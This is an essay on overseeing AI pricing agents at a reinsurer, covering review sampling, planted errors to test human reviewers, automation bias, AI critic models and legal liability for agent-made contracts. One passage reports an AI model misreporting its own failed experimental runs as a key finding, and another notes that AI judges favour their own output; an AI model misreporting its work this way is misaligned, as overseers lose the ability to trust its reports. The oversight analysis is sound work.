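A company can put people at four different points.

| Form of oversight | When a person looks | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | Before it takes effect | Attention falls as trust grows | Large treaties |
| Review of exceptions | Before it takes effect, if a rule flags the case | Nobody sees errors that no rule flags | Unusual cases among small risks |
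| Sampling | Afterwards | Too late for contracts already signed | Measuring the error rate on small risks |
| Supervision of the portfolio | Weekly or monthly, on totals and averages | Misses a single bad contract | Small errors that all point the same way |

A reviewer needs to approve the quote for a $50m layer at the January renewals before it goes out, because one error can cost the reinsurer the full $50m and may stay hidden for a decade. The reviewer can approve only the contract terms, the assumptions about missing data and the final price, rather than all 23 tool calls behind the example quote. That is enough, provided the reviewer has time to do it.

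A company might have 200 treaties left to price in the last ten working days of December. Four reviewers working seven hours a day have 280 hours between them. If checking an agent's draft against the contract takes one hour, or three when the reviewer first works out an independent price, the team can price 40 treaties independently and check the drafts of the other 160, with no time left over. The 40 should include the largest layers, any new wordings and perhaps ten treaties chosen at random. If the team shrinks to three, the company has to decide which treaties to drop, because otherwise the reviewers will decide for themselves by reading faster.

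For the small facultative shares, where a $300 review costs twice what it could save, the company needs a mix of the other forms. Suppose its rules flag 150 of 1,000 quotes, and those 150 contain 20 of the 30 errors. A reviewer who catches 70% of the flagged errors finds 14, and 16 get through, including the 10 in quotes that no one reviewed. With so few files to read, the reviewer might catch 90%, but 12 errors would still get through.

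The rules for flagging cases should not rely only on the agent's reported uncertainty, because an agent can misread a clause and still report high confidence. Checks outside the agent should also flag prices far from last year's, wordings the company has not seen before, and occupation codes that do not match the survey. People may also handle cases badly when the AI gives no answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding some of an AI system's predictions reduced harm overall but led to more missed cases (false negatives).

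Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged files can catch some of the errors that flagging misses. If ten of 850 unflagged files contain errors, a sample of 100 has a 72% chance of including at least one of them.

Supervising the portfolio can reveal pricing bias only if there are enough treaties. If the agent's price and an actuary's typically differ by 10% for random reasons, the average difference over 20 treaties has a standard error of 2.2%, so an average difference of 3% could easily be chance. Over 200 treaties the standard error is 0.7%, and the same difference is very unlikely to be chance.

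### How many decisions to check

If an agent's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the company needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which first holds at n = 299. Finding one error does not end the exercise, but the company then needs 473 decisions with no second error to support the same claim.

This assumes that the checker spots every error. A checker who catches 70% needs 427 clean files, and one who catches 40% needs 748. A second reader costs less than checking several hundred extra files, so it makes sense to check a small sample carefully.

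Many reinsurers write too few treaties in a class to show that an agent's error rate is low. A company with 40 Japanese earthquake treaties can check every one, find no errors and still be unable to rule out, at 95% confidence, an error rate of about 7% on future treaties. Ruling out a 1% error rate would take 299 checks without an error. At 40 treaties a year, that is seven and a half years, and the agent will have changed many times by then.

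Past treaties can fill part of the gap for the agent, as they do in validation. To test the reviewers, the company needs to plant errors. Someone outside the team alters a draft quote, for instance by deleting the flood endorsement from the agent's list of terms, and places it among the real ones. The quoting system must recognise the altered quote and block its release if the reviewer approves it.

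If a reviewer finds 21 of 30 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% range of roughly 52% to 83%. Thirty planted errors are enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who has mostly stopped looking, but not to detect a slip from 70% to 60%. A reviewer who also corrects 21 real errors at a 70% catch rate has probably missed about nine (21 / 0.7 = 30). If real corrections later fall to 12 and the catch rate on planted errors is still 70%, the agent has improved, but if the catch rate has dropped to 40%, the agent is probably still making about 30 errors (12 / 0.4 = 30) and the reviewer is missing more of them.

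The planted errors should resemble real ones. A limit of $50 instead of $50m is so easy to spot that it would make reviewers look more effective than they are. The best source is the list of mistakes the agent made in earlier tests. The company should plant some errors in December, when reviewers are tired. Staff should know that the company plants errors, and managers should not punish individual misses, or reviewers will start flagging everything to be safe.

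### Can a reviewer make up for a missing explanation?

EIOPA lets companies make up for a missing explanation with more human oversight. It also expects them to give the people who oversee AI training specific to their roles and to write down when staff should escalate a case. Whether such oversight can replace an explanation depends on what a reviewer can check without knowing how the agent reached its answer.

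| What the agent produces | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|
| "The attachment point is $50m" | Open the page and look |
| A technical premium of $4.44m | Run the formula again |
| Construction types for 4,000 houses | Check a sample against surveys or photographs |
| "Nothing else in the contract affects flood cover" | Reread the whole contract |
| "New sea walls justify a 10% lower loss" | Form an independent judgement |

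The first rows need no explanation at all. A reviewer can confirm an attachment point in a minute, whatever happened inside the language model.

Omissions are much harder for a reviewer to catch. If the agent reports that page 7 excludes flood, the reviewer will find the exclusion there and accept the answer, missing the endorsement on page 19 that overrides it. The correct page reference makes the wrong answer more convincing. The reviewer can only guard against this by reading all 34 pages, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

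*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. An insurer that follows EIOPA in adding reviewers where explanations are missing may therefore be adding them where they are least effective.

Explanations might not have helped those reviewers much. The same review reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 South Korean pension savers one of two AI-generated investment recommendations, some with a short rationale and some without. The rationale made no detectable difference to how far people followed the advice. This result fits the medical evidence, although the study tested savers rather than underwriters and short rationales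 rather than full explanations.

EIOPA's view holds for outputs that a reviewer can compare with a source or recalculate. For other outputs, human oversight means a person has to redo the work, and the company should budget for that. If it can't afford to, it should leave the decision to an actuary and use the agent to collect the evidence.

### Measures that keep reviewers alert

The most useful measure, and the most expensive, is to have reviewers write down a price before they see the agent's, so that the agent's price cannot influence theirs. In the pension experiment, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations passed through to people's final portfolios. If underwriters reacted to the same degree, an agent that proposed $3.33m instead of $4.44m would lower the final quote by about $0.41m, even after human review.

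Independent pricing needs a rule for settling disagreements, because the pathologists who formed a view first were reluctant to change it even when the AI was right. If the two prices differ by more than 10%, a third person could reread the contract without knowing which price came from the agent.

| Measure | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent price before seeing the agent's | Two extra hours a treaty | The reviewer starts from last year's price, and so did the agent |
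| Planted errors | About 30 hours of review a year for 30 errors, plus the time to prepare them | The errors are too easy |
| Time per case | Almost nothing, because the decision record has the times | A page can be open on the screen while the reviewer is at lunch |
| Override rate | Almost nothing | It falls when the agent improves and also when reviewers stop looking |
| Right to refuse or delay a quote | Some lost business | Reviewers don't use it if their bonus depends on volume |
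| Limit on cases per day | More reviewers, or fewer treaties | Managers suspend it in December |

Very short review times are good evidence of neglect. Nobody can check a 34-page contract in 40 seconds, so a batch of such approvals should trigger an inquiry, much as the 1.2-second reviews alleged in the Cigna case did. Longer times are poor evidence that a reviewer was careful, and requiring a minimum time on screen would only teach people to wait before approving.

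Override rates need even more careful interpretation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice 75% of the time, and people overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. As a result, people and AI together were right about 64% of the time, worse than the AI alone. Changing how the advice was presented altered how often people agreed with it, but hardly improved their ability to tell good advice from bad. If a reinsurer sets its underwriters a target of overriding 5% of quotes, they will meet it, but the reinsurer should expect many of those overrides to be wrong. It would do better to have an expert review a sample of both the overrides and the acceptances.

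Reviewers must be able to use their right to refuse. A reviewer should be able to stop a quote on the last afternoon of December if there is no time to read the contract, and the underwriting manager should then either find someone to read it or let the business go. Suppose the company loses one treaty a year to refusals, and that treaty is like the example layer, which would have earned $1.5m towards the cost of capital. One missed endorsement costs $1.11m in premium each year until someone notices it. These amounts are close enough that a company with a very good agent might reasonably want fewer refusals, but it would need the results on planted errors to know that its agent is that good.

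Incentives also affect how well people review. NaviHealth's staff allegedly risked discipline for departing from an algorithm's projections, which would discourage most people from overriding it. In the small-business lending data, evaluating officers on both the quantity and the quality of their loans improved their use of soft information and reduced incentive problems, but worsened the effects of limited attention. A reinsurer that rewards its reviewers for volume as well as accuracy therefore also needs the daily limit.

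### AI reviewers of AI work

A second AI model can review work without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, and it costs very little. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) tested one on 500 commercial insurance cases for which experienced underwriters had agreed on the decisions. One agent drafted a recommendation, a critic agent looked for errors and unsupported claims, and the first agent revised its draft. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

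| | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the experts' | 92% | 96% |
| Risky cases it would have wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Cases with invented facts | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Planted contradictions it noticed | 13 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Computing cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

The critic found 87% of the real problems, and about one in eight of its flags was a false alarm. In one case, a restaurant's application said it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The agent alone missed the contradiction, and the critic caught it. A treaty could contain a similar contradiction if it excluded flood on page 7 and restored the cover on page 19.

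If a critic removed errors from the 1,000 quotes at the same rate as it removed wrongly accepted cases (72%), about eight of the 30 errors would remain. That is slightly better than the careful human reviewer, at a cost of $260. Roy and Singh call their results an upper bound because they used curated cases and one insurer's guidelines, and real submissions are messier. The critic would be worth having even at half that performance.

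The critic still misses some errors. In another case, a daycare centre on a building's premises triggered a special underwriting rule, but neither the agent nor the critic, which ran on the same model, recognised that the rule applied. A human reviewer who sees "checked by AI" on every file may read less closely, and if the reviewer stops reading, all eight remaining errors get through. The company should show reviewers the critic's objections but not its approvals.

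AI reviewers are weaker on open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Language models used as judges also tend to favour their own output. A model that reviews both the agent's price and the actuary's might therefore favour the agent's regardless of its merit, so it should not settle disagreements between the agent and the actuary.

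In an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment with settings so tight that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing (Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*). An agent in reinsurance could make a similar mistake by reporting that a portfolio is unusually safe when the catastrophe model had failed to locate a fifth of the addresses. The AI models did better on clearly defined tasks, which suggests giving an AI reviewer a narrow job, such as "List every endorsement and say which exclusions it changes", rather than "check this quote".

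### Where the next reviewers will come from

Underwriters learn to notice a strange clause by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. If AI agents read the ordinary ones, junior staff may never acquire the skill they need as reviewers. Speakers from the insurer Markel and other firms raised this problem at a webinar reported in Intelligent Insurer's *AI is changing workers' comp and small commercial* (2026). Reece Adams of Markel was more hopeful, saying that underwriters can spend less time gathering data and more time assessing risk.

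PwC's *AI and the insurance workforce* reports from the firm's own consulting projects that AI often concentrates expertise in small, experienced groups as it takes over routine work. PwC sells advice on this problem and gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown. Two other studies suggest that junior staff benefit most from a good agent but are least able to cope with a bad answer. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong. Dreyfuss and Hoong found that less experienced loan specialists did worse without AI and gained more from it.

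Reviewing an agent's drafts is poor training on its own, because trainees see a finished answer before they have to think of one. It would be better for each junior underwriter to price about 30 treaties a year without the agent, then go through the differences with a senior colleague. At a day and a half per treaty, this takes each junior 45 days, or a fifth of a working year. For ten juniors, it costs about two full-time salaries.

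Besides training, the money gives the company 300 prices that are independent of the agent. Once a senior underwriter has corrected them, they can serve as the comparison that portfolio supervision needs. The company will also have ten more people who can price a treaty without the agent if its supplier fails in mid-December.

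## Who answers for a decision an agent has made binding

Even careful reviewers miss errors, and a faulty control can let a quote out before anyone reviews it. Suppose someone changes a setting in the quoting system in the last week of December, and the agent's quote for the layer of $50m above $50m goes to the broker without an underwriter's release. The agent has missed the flood endorsement, so the premium is $3.33m instead of $4.44m. The agent had no authority to bind anything, but the broker accepts within the hour. In September a named storm floods the coast, and the cedent claims the full $50m.

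### Whether there is a contract

A reinsurer will probably have to pay when its agent has made a binding decision. Software cannot be a party to a contract, so courts treat what it does as the act of whoever uses it. The Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) describes a 2007 English case in which brokers used a program to price and conclude policies on criteria that insurers had agreed in advance, without referring each risk to them. The High Court held the insurers to policies they did not yet know about, because they had invited brokers to contract this way.

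UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, put the same principle into its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which has no force until a state enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system to take such actions, even if the result was unexpected. The text covers systems that can respond differently to the same input, as language models do. It also covers the performance of contracts, so a claims agent's letter refusing a claim would have legal effect.

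An agent's lack of authority probably doesn't release the reinsurer from a firm quote the agent issued. A broker who has never seen the company's internal limits can only judge by what is visible, which is a firm quote on a platform the reinsurer connected the agent to. When a human employee exceeds a private limit in this way, English law usually holds the employer to the contract. The result would be different if the broker knew that only a named underwriter could commit the company, so the reinsurer should state that on every quote and in the platform's terms.

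If an agent replies "terms agreed" to a broker's email, a court would ask what a reasonable broker would have understood by those words. If the agent had been negotiating the treaty from a company address and no important term was still open, the broker could fairly read the reply as acceptance. A standing notice that only a signed slip commits the reinsurer would make that reading much harder to defend.

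### When a mistake undoes the contract

*Quoine v B2C2* is the leading case on mistakes in contracts between programs. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using software that its director, Boonen, had designed. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case market data ran out. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems and the exchange ran short of orders. Quoine's platform then automatically closed two customers' positions by buying ether at the best price on offer, B2C2's fallback price. The customers paid about 250 times the market rate in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

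Four of the five judges held that the contracts stood. At common law, a mistake by one side makes a contract void only if it concerns a term of the contract and the other side actually knew of it. The customers were wrong about how the platform would behave, not about the terms, which were what the programs had produced. To decide whose knowledge counts when no person sees the deal, the majority looked at the programmer, or whoever was running the program, from the writing of the code until the contract was made. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his price, and had meant to exploit that. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so Quoine lost.

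In pricing, it matters whether a mistake concerns a term of the contract or only a reason for agreeing to it. The Singapore judges cite an English case in which a company settled a shipping claim after using the wrong date in its calculation. The other side noticed and said nothing, but the settlement stood because the date was not a term of the settlement. A reinsurer whose agent makes a modelling error is in the same position.

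| What the agent did | Does the mistake concern a term? | Did the broker know? | Likely result under English law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the catastrophe model without storm surge | No | Makes no difference | The contract stands |
| Read the contract as excluding flood | Yes | No | The contract stands |
| Did the same, and wrote "price assumes flood is excluded" in the quote | Yes | Probably | The reinsurer may escape |
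| Quoted $3,330 instead of $3.33m | Yes, the price | Almost certainly | The reinsurer should escape |

The example quote belongs in the second row. A premium 25% below the right one might make a broker curious, but reinsurers' prices differ and a broker's job is to find a low one. An easy precaution for the third row is to have the agent list its main assumptions about the contract in every quote. An honest broker can then correct any errors before accepting, and a dishonest one can hardly deny having known about them.

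Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's own reaction, the next morning, was an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades because nobody else had yet relied on them. His test is fairer when a price is absurd, but it would not help with the $3.33m quote, which a reasonable broker could take for a competitive price. It also relies on a power to grant relief for mistakes on grounds of fairness, which Singapore courts recognise but English courts, on balance, seem to reject.

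The majority's test fits a language-model agent poorly. The judges reasoned that a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so its programmer's intentions are a guide to what it does. But the engineers who trained a language model did not know about the treaty, and the underwriter who wrote the agent's instructions could not have predicted how it would read page 19. A court would probably look at the people who instructed and ran the agent, since the majority's test also covered whoever was running the program. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this point and decided to leave it to judges.

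An optional article of the model law would protect a reinsurer more than English law does. Under it, the other party could not rely on an automated action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. But a reinsurer that has tested its agent properly has a report showing how often the agent misreads contracts, and the cedent would use it to argue that the reinsurer should have expected the misreading.

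The parties can avoid much of this by agreeing their own rule. Quoine had a clause letting it cancel trades at aberrant prices, but the trial judge found that the clause had never become part of the agreement with users. Under the terms that did apply, a filled order was "irreversible". *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard clauses for business contracts generally, prepared for the European Law Institute. The Institute had not approved the clauses as of the May 2026 draft.

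### What a reinsurer knows when no person took part

A reinsurer that cannot get out of the contract may still be able to pay less if the cedent left something out of its submission. Under the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*, a business that buys insurance must give the insurer a fair presentation of the risk. The official notes to the Act, *Commentary on Sections*, confirm that this covers reinsurance, with the cedent as the insured. The cedent must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. Unless the reinsurer asks, the cedent can leave out what the reinsurer already knows, ought to know or is presumed to know.

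Under section 5, the reinsurer knows something only if an individual who takes part in the decision to accept the risk knows it. It ought to know what other staff should have passed on to that individual, and what it holds in records readily available to that individual. If an agent alone accepts the treaty, no such individual exists. Read literally, section 5 then means that the reinsurer neither knows nor ought to know anything about the cedent, even if its agent has opened the cedent's files. The reinsurer is still presumed to know what the Act presumes every insurer to know, such as common knowledge and the ordinary features of the business it insures.

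This does not help the reinsurer with the flood endorsement, because the cedent disclosed it by sending the contract. But suppose the cedent's loss history omits a flood claim that the reinsurer itself paid two years ago, and that the agent would have charged $4.44m if it had seen the claim. If an underwriter had worked on the file, the cedent would have a good answer, because the claim was in the reinsurer's own records. Without an underwriter, the cedent is in breach on the literal reading. The usual remedy for a breach that was neither deliberate nor reckless is to reduce the claim in proportion to the premium. The reinsurer charged 75% of the price it would have charged, so it would pay $37.5m instead of $50m, saving $12.5m because it left the decision to an agent.

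A court would try to avoid that result. It could hold that the managers who set the agent's criteria took part in the decision, so that the company's records would count again. The official notes weigh against this reading because they describe section 5 as aimed at those involved in "the particular underwriting decision". However, the Act treats the cedent as knowing whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, even if nobody carried one out. It would be odd to hold the cedent to that standard but excuse the reinsurer because it had replaced its underwriters with an agent.

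Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?* suggests that the law could also move the other way, with courts treating insurers as knowing whatever a market-standard AI system would have found, for example in company filings or satellite images. The firm adds that courts have not yet addressed the point. It also expects arguments about the rule that a presentation must be "reasonably clear and accessible", which Parliament included to stop buyers hiding bad news in thousands of pages. A cedent may claim that nothing is hidden any more, because an agent can read that much. The reinsurer has a good reply, since agents do worse on long documents with many conditions.

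Until a court decides, a cedent should disclose everything again at each renewal, including what it told the reinsurer the year before. It can also ask for a clause stating that the reinsurer knows whatever is in its own underwriting and claims files, and a reinsurer that intends to deal fairly loses little by agreeing to one.

The reinsurer must also prove that full disclosure would have changed its decision. In *AXA v Arab Insurance Group*, a reinsurer tried to avoid two loss-making treaties because it had not seen certain loss statistics. According to CMS, it failed because its underwriter could not convince the court that he would have declined the treaties if he had seen the statistics. The case predates the Act but is relevant to policies written since, according to Mondaq's *Insurance Act 2015 Court of Appeal considers duty of fair presentation*.

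An agent cannot give evidence, but a reinsurer that still has the version it used can rerun it with the undisclosed flood claim added and show the court how often the premium rises. This may be more persuasive than an underwriter's recollection ten years later. The rerun can also defeat the reinsurer's case, because a fact that the agent ignores cannot have changed its price. Davey (2025), in *Fair presentation of the risk in the twenty-first century*, discusses a dispute involving an insurer whose simple rating model used factors such as the amount insured and the type of trade. He cites it as showing that it may not always be enough to prove that the outcome would have been different "but for" the breach.

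Davey says Singapore still applies the original 1906 rules. Under those rules, the reinsurer's only remedy for non-disclosure is to avoid the whole contract, so the cedent in the example could lose $50m there instead of $12.5m.

### Who answers to the supervisor

The supervisor will want to know how an agent with no authority could send a firm quote and why nobody noticed for nine months, but it will not decide whether the cedent gets its money. Article 40 of Solvency II gives the board ultimate responsibility for the company's compliance, and Article 49 keeps the company fully responsible for work it outsources, so it cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software supplier. Directors should be able to show that they approved the agent's limits, that someone tested those limits, and that news of a failed control would have reached them. They do not need to have known about the setting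 itself.

The actuarial function has a narrower duty. Article 48 requires it to give the board an opinion on the company's underwriting policy, and the detailed rules require that opinion to cover whether premiums will be enough to pay claims and expenses. It does not approve individual quotes, so it has not failed if one treaty is priced at $3.33m, but it would have failed if there were a pattern of such prices. If an agent helps to price €400m of a company's €2bn of premium and no actuary has compared its prices with independent ones, the opinion has little basis for that fifth of the business.

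The UK's senior managers regime adds personal accountability by making named people responsible for the main areas of an insurer's business, and regulators can fine or ban them. The regime has no prescribed responsibility for AI, but the FCA places AI governance broadly with the heads of operations and risk, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services*. In the example, the chief underwriting officer could say that operations changed the setting, operations could say that underwriting owned the agent, and the chief risk officer could say that both had reported the limits as working. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to choose one responsible manager now and record the choice in that person's statement of responsibilities.

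Managers have reason to worry about answering for an agent's decisions. Nobody can foresee which clause a language model will misread, and the supplier can change the model without the manager's consent. A manager could lose their career over an error that diligence would not have prevented. Able people may refuse the role, or accept it and block useful agents to protect themselves.

The law is less harsh than this suggests. To act against a manager over the company's breach, a regulator has to show that the manager failed to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. Anyone who had read the test results could have predicted that the agent would misread some treaties and that a setting would one day be wrong, though nobody could have predicted the misreading of page 19 in this treaty. The manager answers for whether the company's controls allowed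 a $50m quote to be sent on the basis of a single setting.

The regime exists because large companies can otherwise divide a decision among so many people that nobody is responsible for it, and agents make that easier. Agents therefore strengthen the case for a named manager, provided that the manager has the power to stop the agent and the budget to test it, and that regulators judge the manager's steps by what people knew in December, before the storm. The guidance that the Treasury Committee requested from the FCA could help regulators make that judgment.

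Enforcement offers little guidance so far. Addleshaw Goddard says parts of the UK framework are untested in their application to AI, and its survey of the regulators' work cites no enforcement action over an AI agent. Reinsurers usually arbitrate in private, so a tribunal could already have ruled on a contract made by an AI agent without the rest of the market knowing.

### Who pays for the error

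The cost of the error depends on what the reinsurer would have done without it. If the reinsurer would have written the layer at $4.44m, it would still have owed $50m after the storm, and the error cost it $1.11m of premium. If it would have declined the layer because it already had enough exposure on that coast, the error cost it the claim less the premium it received, or $46.67m.

The reinsurer may first try to recover its loss from the supplier of the language model. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims to other law, so the supply contract largely decides them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) says that AI providers often disclaim consequential damages, and a supplier would argue that a storm claim is a clear example of such damages. The reinsurer also has to show that the supplier broke a promise, and a model's misreading of a treaty does that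 only if the supplier promised correct readings.

Suppliers have good reason to limit their liability. If 50 customers each lost $46.67m through one defect, the supplier would owe $2.3bn. A reinsurer is more likely to negotiate a higher liability cap for specific failures within the supplier's control, such as changing the model without notice or leaking a cedent's data.

Professional indemnity insurance is poorly suited to this loss. It covers claims by others for a company's professional mistakes, whereas the cedent is only asking for what the reinsurance contract promises. The reinsurer's loss comes from a bad bargain, which insurers rarely cover. The policy is more likely to pay if the reinsurer supplied a pricing agent to a cedent and the cedent sued over the agent's errors.

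Cover written specifically for agents may fill some of the gap. Xu and colleagues propose a policy with a deductible D, a limit C and a share ρ of each loss that the customer keeps. For a loss S that the evidence ties fully to the agent, it would pay

(1 − ρ) × min(max(S − D, 0), C)

The table uses a deductible of $1m, a limit of $10m, a 20% share for the reinsurer and a supplier's cap of $0.6m. It is also based on the optimistic assumption that both the supplier and the insurer accept the claim.

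| | Would have charged $4.44m | Would have declined |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the error | $1.11m | $46.67m |
| Paid by the supplier | $0.60m | $0.60m |
| Paid by the agent policy | $0.09m | $8.00m |
| Left with the reinsurer | $0.42m | $38.07m |

The reinsurer bears most of any large loss itself, so limiting what its agent can commit protects it far better than its contracts with others do.

Insurers also have trouble pricing such a policy because there is no history of settled claims for AI agents yet. Xu and colleagues estimated losses from agents' recorded actions and the value of what each customer had at stake. In a simulated portfolio, this method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. They generated the losses with their own rules, so the result shows that the method is consistent but is weak evidence about real claims. They also argue that insurers can price only agents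 with a defined role and restricted permissions. That argument is more useful to a reinsurer, which should want both regardless of pricing.

Most existing policies do not mention agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most agent risk sits unpriced in cyber, professional and general liability policies, and that insurers are starting to exclude it. Trout works for a company that insures AI risk and would gain from a market in separate policies. Still, the concern that one defect could produce claims on many policies at once is sound, because three suppliers' models account for over 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers for now exclude losses from failures at those suppliers.

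A policy exclusion for "any loss arising from the use of AI" could apply to almost every file in a company where agents read all the submissions. The company should ask its insurer to limit the exclusion to decisions that no person reviewed, and keep records that prove each review took place. Reinsurers that cover an insurer's professional indemnity business may also be covering losses caused by AI agents, even though neither party priced them into the treaty.

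### When the cedent, the broker and the reinsurer all use agents

Suppose the cedent's agent assembles the submission, the broker's agent writes in a two-page summary that the contract excludes flood, and the reinsurer's agent prices from the summary. The full contract is attached, with the endorsement on page 19. After the storm, the reinsurer argues that the summary misrepresented the risk. The cedent replies that the Act lets a presentation consist of several documents and that the contract corrected the summary.

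If the reinsurer wins, it pays $37.5m, and the cedent tries to recover the other $12.5m from its broker. That money would normally come from the broker's professional indemnity policy, unless the policy now excludes AI. If the cedent wins, the reinsurer pays $50m and has no obvious claim against the broker, who was working for the cedent. Both cedents and reinsurers therefore have a reason to check whether the broker's policy covers the use of AI agents before they rely on the broker's summaries.

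It is also harder to prove that someone knew of a mistake when a program accepts the quote. Under the majority's test in *Quoine*, the main evidence becomes the instructions the cedent or broker gave that program. An instruction to "accept the best terms from a reinsurer rated A or higher" is ordinary buying, but one that says "if a quote is less than half the next lowest, accept at once before the reinsurer can withdraw it" shows that someone expected mistakes and planned to profit from them. The reinsurer will not have those instructions, so it would have to ask a court or tribunal to order their disclosure.

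A clause in the placing terms would be quicker. It might let the reinsurer cancel within two working days if its premium was more than 20% below the median of the quotes the broker received, with cover continuing for a week while the cedent found a replacement. The example quote of $3.33m is 25% below the median of $4.44m, so the reinsurer could cancel if someone there looked at it in time. The clause would give no protection if most of the reinsurers shared a model and missed the same endorsement.
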